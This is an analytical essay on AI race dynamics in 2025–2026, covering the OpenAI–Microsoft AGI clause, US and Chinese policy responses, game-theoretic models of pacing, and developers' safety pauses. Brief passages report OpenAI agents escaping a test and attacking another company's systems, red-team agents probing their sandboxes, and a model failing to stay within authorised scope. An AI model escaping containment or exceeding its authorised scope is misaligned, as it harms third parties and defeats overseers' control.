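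OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied money to AGI more directly. The partnership began in 2019, and under its early terms OpenAI's board could decide that the company had reached AGI, which would have limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. A revision in late 2025 required an independent panel of experts to check any such claim. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI was also paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Under the 2025 terms, those payments would have ended if the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

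These terms gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement. If OpenAI earned $50 billion in a year, for example, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion. Neither company had to slow down, and OpenAI stood to gain by reaching the milestone sooner.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged (joint statement quoted in Willison, 2026). Two months later, they removed the AGI condition. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too.

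Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The full contract is not public, but Greg Brockman said the same in September, which supports their reading. Under the terms in force until April, Brockman's claim that OpenAI had reached AGI could have started a dispute over billions of dollars a year.

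## How governments responded to AI milestones

Governments don't lose customers when a foreign company releases a new model, so they have more freedom than AI companies in how they respond. They can treat a rival's success as a defeat they must reverse, take it as a warning to slow down, or leave their companies to deal with it. South Korea treated AlphaGo's success as a national defeat. In March 2016, the program beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. Two days after the last game, the government announced it would invest 1 trillion won, then about $860 million, in AI over five years. Officials did not make clear how much of the money was new.

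It is also hard to tell new policy from old in two larger cases, which commentators have called AI's "Sputnik moments." The United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The comparison holds only if an AI milestone makes a government do something it was not already about to do.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan on 8 July 2017, six weeks after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment.

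Chinese officials had been working on AI policy for at least two years, so they did not have to write a plan covering research, industry, education and the military from scratch in six weeks. They included AI in their "Internet Plus" programme of July 2015, before AlphaGo was famous, and published a three-year plan for the AI industry in May 2016. They also had an American example to follow in the White House's reports on AI policy, published in October 2016.

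The Lee Sedol match probably mattered more than the Ke Jie match, because it came 16 months before the plan. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee's defeat had a profound effect on the country's politicians. If they were right, AlphaGo raised the priority of an existing policy. Nobody can say how ambitious the plan would have been without AlphaGo.

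The plan then alarmed Americans. Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, warned in November 2017 that "by 2030, they will dominate the industries of AI". The following year Congress set up a commission on AI and national security, which Schmidt chaired. In February 2019 Trump ordered federal agencies to give AI research priority, but he provided no new money. As in the missile gap, Americans were responding to what they expected a rival to have in several years.

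### DeepSeek R1 and the American response

Within days of R1's release on 20 January 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026) report in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated the model as proof that China had taken the lead.

Some of the American policies that people associate with R1 were older. Six days before the release, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14141* (White House, 2025), which described AI infrastructure as a matter of national security. The order directed agencies to find federal land for AI data centres and lease it to developers (AGORA, *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025).

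The deadline for Trump's AI Action Plan also predates the alarm over DeepSeek's R1. On 23 January, three days after R1's release, Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write the plan, in an order reprinted in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Nvidia's shares did not collapse until 27 January. Trump had also campaigned on replacing Biden's AI policy, so the plan would almost certainly have existed without DeepSeek. It came out on 23 July, one day after the deadline.

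R1 probably influenced the plan's contents. The plan encourages American companies to release open-weight models, and it calls for a federal testing centre to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Both measures make more sense given that a Chinese open-weight model had become one of the most downloaded in the world.

The chip restrictions are mixed evidence of a response to R1. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. DeepSeek had trained its models on the H800, another Nvidia chip with specifications reduced for the Chinese market, and a House committee that month accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the rules. But the United States had been tightening these controls since 2022, so R1 may only have brought the decision forward. The government also agreed to allow H20 sales again in July,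 and in December Trump said that China could buy the more powerful H200. He would probably not have offered China better chips within a year if he had been determined to reverse a defeat.

Trump's first public reaction was to call DeepSeek's R1 "a wake-up call for our industries". Congress had created a new agency and a large new budget after Sputnik, but it created neither in response to R1, and the extra spending came from companies.

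Liu and Widder compared how officials and the public in the United States and China discussed DeepSeek's R1. American officials took DeepSeek's success with restricted chips as evidence that the export controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Xinhua took it as evidence that the controls had failed. American officials also argued that R1's low computing needs made it more urgent to build data centres quickly, though those needs could have been a reason to build fewer.

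Liu and Widder conclude that people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof that a race exists. Their evidence is about what people said, so it cannot show which decisions the talk caused. It does show that officials used the model to support policies they already favoured, so the model alone did not determine their response.

### American policy since July 2025

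The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, contains more than 90 measures. It promises fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres and power plants, and more exports of American AI to allies. It compares AI to the space race but names no equivalent of the Moon landing. It argues that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. A country has to defend that lead for as long as others are trying to build a larger ecosystem, so the plan sets no point at which the race would be over.

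Trump talks about winning in AI and staying ahead in it almost interchangeably. In September 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", Rendall and colleagues report. Later that month he told executives "we have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name is misleading. An executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and defines the two as the same thing, according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration, for example, now uses the term for software that checks nutrition labels.

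The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond to them. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

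Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, reports that the task force will leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI's risks. The task force will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks. If the task force follows that reasoning, it could treat evidence of danger as another reason to develop AI faster.

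Trump created the task force a month after OpenAI's president said he believed the company had reached AGI. The claim was disputed, but it came from a company in the leading country, and the government responded by organising to keep the lead. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. The founding memorandum, quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), says that American leadership in AI must "be safeguarded against compromise".

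### China's AI Plus plan

In August 2025 China's State Council published its plan for "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy and government. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government, and international cooperation. Its targets for adoption of "new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and other applications" are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is supposed to have become an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The plan also calls for better models and more basic research, but sets no date for AGI.

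According to Minval's account of the Foreign Policy article, nobody has explained exactly what the percentages measure. If 70 out of 100 factories each installed one smart camera, officials might claim 70% adoption, even though people and older machines still did nearly all the work. Beijing could therefore announce success without much change in how people work.

In January 2026, the Chinese government said that by 2027 it wanted 1,000 industrial AI agents and 1,000 companies to serve as examples of how to use AI. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, though most industrial robots do not need advanced AI.

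### Whether China is racing to AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before China does. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Critics pointed out that the commission's report gave little evidence of a Chinese government programme with that aim.

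Some evidence supports Helberg's view. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. Chinese executives have been clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Researchers at Georgetown University have argued that wide use of AI may be China's route to AGI, because robots and factories could provide the experience that more general systems need.

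Those who disagree mostly point to what the Chinese government funds and measures. Rendall and colleagues think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. He thinks Beijing is in many ways more worried about AI than Washington is, especially about job losses and political stability. But he doesn't expect Americans' fear of losing control of their own systems to make Beijing slow down.

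China's chip purchases are a useful test of whether Beijing thinks AGI is a few years away and would decide the contest. If it did, it should want every advanced chip it could get. Yet Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chip industry. He had a motive to play down the importance of the chips his government sells, but Chinese officials had also discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. A government that turns down foreign chips accepts slower progress in the short term so that it can later be independent.

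On balance, the evidence suggests that the Chinese state is mainly pursuing wide use of AI, while several Chinese companies pursue AGI. The state may prefer wide use partly because China has too few chips to train the largest models, and applications need fewer. Its aims could change once China can make its own chips. Signs of a change would include the government giving most of the country's best chips to one or two developers, or paying for a training cluster larger than any existing product needs.

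### What a rival's AGI would change for each state

Suppose an American company announces AGI in 2028 and Beijing believes it. If China had been racing for a single prize, it might give up, or start a crash programme in case it could still win. If it had been aiming for wide use of AI, it would still have the same reasons to continue. Minval describes a company in Guangdong that trains a quality-control model on images from smart cameras, saving more than $140,000 a year. The company would save just as much after the announcement, and might save more if Chinese developers learned from the American system.

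The Chinese government may lose interest in its programme to spread the use of AI once nearly every company that could benefit is using it, whether or not anyone has built AGI. A forecast based on American milestones would miss this change because it depends on conditions inside China.

The main exception is security. An American AGI that seemed to threaten China's nuclear forces or government networks could make Beijing care about relative strength, even if it had previously cared mostly about factories. China kept a small nuclear force for decades before deciding it needed a larger one, so its present priorities don't reliably predict what it would do if it felt threatened.

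The United States aims to stay ahead, so it also has little reason to stop. It would want to protect its lead if it built AGI first, or regain the lead if China did. Both governments could therefore keep competing after the same milestone, for different reasons.

### Public and private money

Congress could end Apollo because it funded the program, but private investors provide most of the money for American AI. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The American figure is 23 times the Chinese one and almost as much as Apollo cost up to its first landing.

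The Chinese figure counts private investment in AI companies, so it omits most of what the state provides through government investment funds, public data centres and cheap loans. One state AI fund, set up three days before R1's release, has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). The figure also omits what large companies spend from their own earnings. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $17 billion a year, which is more than the index's figure for all of China.

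The American figure leaves out company spending too, including most of the roughly $410 billion in capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2025. Bank of America estimated that year that Chinese AI capital expenditure would reach $84 billion to $98 billion, including about $56 billion from the government. On these broader measures, the American lead falls to a factor of between four and five, although the two totals cover slightly different things.

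| Funding | Billion dollars | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo up to the first landing, all years, in 2025 prices | about 290 | Congress |
| US private AI investment, 2025 | 285.9 | Investors |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | 13.4 | Congress |
| Chinese private AI investment, 2025 | 12.4 | Investors |
| Chinese AI capital expenditure, 2025 | 84 to 98 | Mostly the government |

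The American economy is much larger than it was in the 1960s, so the comparison with Apollo is less dramatic when spending is measured as a share of the economy. NASA's budget was about 0.7% of the economy at Apollo's height in the mid-1960s, and private AI investment was about 0.9% in 2025.

Federal programmes are small beside these sums. Most of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion request was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national platform for using AI in science, but the founding order named no budget, according to Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*. If Congress lost interest in AI and cancelled these programmes, companies would keep building frontier models. The Chinese government could reduce China's AI effort more directly, because it funds a larger share of that effort.

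Governments can still slow private developers in other ways, because they control permits for power plants and data centres, chip exports, and access to foreign customers. Minval reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models worldwide to comply with sudden American export restrictions. The suspension stopped sales for a time but didn't stop Anthropic from developing new models.

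The same month, Trump signed an order that sets up a classified testing process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order's stated policy is to work with companies and strengthen "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026), although identifying these models is a necessary first step towards regulating them.

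Buying AI gives the government less power over the industry's total effort. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to put eight AI companies' systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The four contracts it had signed with AI developers in 2025 were worth at most $200 million each. Together they came to less than 0.3% of that year's private investment, so cancelling them would not have changed how fast the industry moved.

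### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before the end of November. At the September meeting in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and to begin a regular dialogue on the technology. Like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, the channel could help the two governments handle an accident, but it does not limit what either side builds.

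Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's risks and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that could restrict AI.

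The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, according to Bessent, that AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent added that the new agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A country could indeed keep the promise and still develop military AI as fast as it liked. Udinmwen noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

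Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Companies based in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day the two leaders met, and China threatened countermeasures.

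No Chinese AI milestone explains the timing of the rule. It came days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, and officials in Beijing blamed the rule on divisions within Trump's administration, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump was willing to trade with China as long as the United States stayed ahead, and he suggested that week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

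In Shenzhen, the US and Chinese governments promised more cooperation on AI but announced no limit on training, computing power or the release of new models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

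## Whether danger slows rivals where success does not

A milestone can also slow rivals by frightening them. If a new model can break into well-defended computers, its developer and everyone else learn that the next one might do serious harm. Nobody has won, and the prize may even look bigger, but each rival now has a reason to want all of them to slow down. People in the industry use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

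Fear slows rivals only if each also expects slowing down to leave it better off, given what it thinks the others will do. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, kept adding warheads even after the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban that followed.

### Two companies and a shared disaster

In September 2026 Fudenberg and Koh worked out when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which stands for alignment research and society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more capable company passes the safety level. After that, a disaster can happen at any time, which would end both companies' profits for good.

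Until a disaster happens, a company earns exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. α sets how much a company gains from its own progress, and β sets how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model, so danger is the only reason to hold back.

Because the danger grows as a race goes on, Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing by using an "effective hazard", the constant risk of disaster that would give racing the same value as the growing risk does.

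Suppose *g* is 0.5, α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. Profits grow by about 4% a year if both companies race and about 2% if both stay level with safety. If they start tied at the safety level, they do at least as well by both staying level with safety as by both racing when the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 per year. Giving up two percentage points of growth is worth it to avoid a 2% yearly risk of losing everything.

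This calculation compares two outcomes that neither company can choose alone, so it is not the full condition for equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither company can do better by changing only its own plan. If its rival races anyway, a leader that slows to the speed of safety gives up five points of growth instead of two, because the rival's progress still hurts it. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, or 0.05 per year.

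The table adds a discount rate of 10% a year and measures each outcome in years of current profit.

| Effective hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 12.5 | 8.3 | Pacing only |

At 3%, both companies would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. If a company that is level with its rival slows down alone, the world is no safer, because the danger depends on whoever is ahead. Frightening news can move the companies from the first row to the second, which makes restraint possible, but they also need some reason to trust each other.

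Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall to 1% and 2.5%, because companies that keep pace with safety give up less growth.

An alarm can also come too late to slow the leader. In this model, existing AI systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up with them. If safety is far behind, a pause means years of lost growth while a disaster remains possible, so the leader does better to keep racing.

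The weakest assumption may be that every disaster hurts both companies equally. If an accident would ruin only one company, that company would have a private reason to be careful, and its rival would stand to gain. The companies are also assumed to know exactly how dangerous their models are, but real developers don't know this.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide what they are building. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival sees nothing. With *g* at 0.5, a company that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Its rival could then race too, but could not make up the lost ground.

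The companies can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 3%, pacing can survive a delay of almost five years. At 2.1%, barely above the cutoff, it fails if the delay is longer than about five months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI describe the same problem in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They say that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI has begun publishing its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better).

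Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a score limit that nobody will cross until they can monitor their models well enough. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki concedes that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could stay within the limit and still race. Rivals would also have to trust the company's reported scores or have someone check them.

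### When a state would choose to pause

Governments compete for security as well as money, which might make them less willing to slow down. But in the May 2026 preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. They model the race as two states each choosing once whether to race or pause. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses avoids causing a catastrophe but is less likely to win.

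Winning safely is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be larger than anything they could win. Suppose neither state is ahead and both are fairly sure of what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, both race if *C* is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9. In between, each wants to do whatever the other does.

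These are nearly the same three regions as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a gap between the rivals adds another possibility. Suppose *C* is 2 and one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader then pauses because it has little to gain from extra speed, while the follower races because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. Danger can therefore slow the leader but not the follower, which is the reverse of the discouragement effect.

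In Roussel and colleagues' game, a state that "pauses" against an equally capable racing rival still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, so the choice is closer to careful versus hasty development than to stopping versus racing. The game ends when somebody wins, so it can't show what the loser would do next, a limitation they acknowledge.

They also claim that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls, open letters, safety summits and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The polls are good evidence of public worry, but American policy was moving the other way when the paper came out.

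### What the companies paused

In 2026 developers held back some work because of danger. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest on the company's own scale. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company's systems.

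Astra's Critical rating is the closest thing in the record to a milestone that revealed a danger. It led OpenAI to restrict what customers could do with the model, but OpenAI still began releasing it two days after confirming the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

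The table lists the main pauses and delays of the year. Some affected training and others only release, so their lengths are not directly comparable.

| Developer | Start in 2026 | Scope | End | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | Release of its Mythos model | June | Loss of much of a lead of several months, by Dario Amodei's account |
| OpenAI | August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks later for the first; 28 August for the second | Astra's release began on 3 September |
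| Anthropic | August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks later | Opus 5.5 still came out on 22 September |
| OpenAI | Between 20 and 25 September | Training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Training resumed on 1 October | Tighter security and no internet access during training |
| OpenAI | Late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI dropped the planned October date | Customers did not get the October update |
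| Anthropic | November | First stage of training for its next model | January at the earliest | A delay of at least six weeks |
| Anthropic | November | General release of new frontier models | When it can detect misuse better | Still in force in early December |

OpenAI began its September pause after a research model got limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training stopped for between six and eleven days. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage but has given no figure. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

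Anthropic's delay in November is different because no accident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that he would extend it if progress by January was too slow. A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. If so, that move could matter more than the six-week delay because it may last longer.

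Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already described it in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus is dated 26 October, so Anthropic did not invent the delay for its announcement on 30 November.

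### Calls to slow the whole frontier

A delay by one company does little if its rivals carry on, and many people building AI have asked for a way to slow all companies at once. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Fudenberg and Koh put the later total at more than 1,300.

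The letter did not ask anyone to pause yet. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, said he signed partly because it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge could matter a great deal in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where whether companies race depends on what they expect each other to do.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, and has since begun working with some.

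*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the general direction. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety and security reasons.

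On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but is voluntary and has no legal force. By early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

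### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can help build its own successors. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety research, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

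A waiting period slows a fast developer much more than a slow one. Suppose each model takes six months to produce and has to wait 60 days before it can help with the next. Each generation then takes eight months instead of six, or less if researchers keep working with the older model during the wait. If AI cut production time to one month, the same wait would triple the time per generation, from one month to three. Even if production time fell almost to zero, nobody could complete more than about six generations a year. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the limit would be about 26.

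OpenAI replied the same day with a proposal to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human ability. The limit would rise as safety techniques improved, and developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman propose common limits on the race but not an end to it, writing that developers must continue to compete "commercially and nationally".

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had warned a day earlier that people might lose control of superintelligence. Common Dreams quotes a Berkeley statistician, Will Fithian, who noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down.

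### Reasons to keep going

Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause before any of this happened. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

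The change makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down but a company level with its rivals cannot. It also means that Anthropic is least likely to stop when the race is closest, which is when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The November delay therefore seems to go beyond what the new policy required, though Anthropic chose its length and can end it at any time.

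Danger can also be a reason to compete harder. A shared danger restrains rivals only if they fear the technology more than they fear each other having it. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also thinks a careful company has more influence over the rest of the industry when it leads, though he admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

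The American government has mostly favored fast development. Trump said in September that the United States was not going to put on the brakes, according to the Associated Press. On the day he signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI. His talks with Xi Jinping have set no limit on either country's AI development.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's legislative plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. He said a big developer with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than businesses with many small custom models.

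Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give some support to this suspicion. If β rises from 0.06 to 0.09 in the earlier example, so that progress mostly takes customers from the rival, joint pacing beats joint racing at an effective hazard of only 0.5%, but racing remains an equilibrium up to 5%. Companies in that position would welcome a law that slowed everyone, even if the danger were small, but none of them would want to slow down first. Their calls for regulation can therefore be sincere but poor evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

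Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligence safe will require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so the United States would be overtaken if it slowed down for years and China did not. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show Beijing it is serious, then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

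American politics could also shift. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. In late November, Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to act, though Trump could still veto such a bill.

### Less rivalry, or interrupted work

The pauses mainly affected how much risk the developers accepted. OpenAI gave up a release it could have sold, and Anthropic put off a training run. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI also held off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A company that cared only about staying ahead would probably not have done all this, although another accident could also have led to lawsuits, regulatory penalties and lost customers.

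The largest companies kept raising their capital expenditure, and there is little sign that development slowed overall. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and kept that doubled pace for the other 46, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before.

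Rivals did not stop when one developer did. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, when its next training run was already on hold. Work on these models began long before the pauses, so their release does not show that anyone sped up to exploit a rival's pause.

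So far, danger has interrupted particular work at OpenAI and Anthropic without reducing the rivalry between developers. Most of the completed pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI ended its September halt after fixing the security problem that caused it. Companies in many industries likewise stop a production line after an accident without competing any less.

Anthropic's current delay could turn out differently, because it depends on meeting a general standard of safety rather than repairing one fault. First place changes hands so often that Anthropic could miss a turn in the lead by delaying six weeks. If a rival is ahead in January and Anthropic still extends the delay, that would be much better evidence of reduced drive than anything in 2026. Investors did not seem worried about the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds were also due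 to buy the stock that day.
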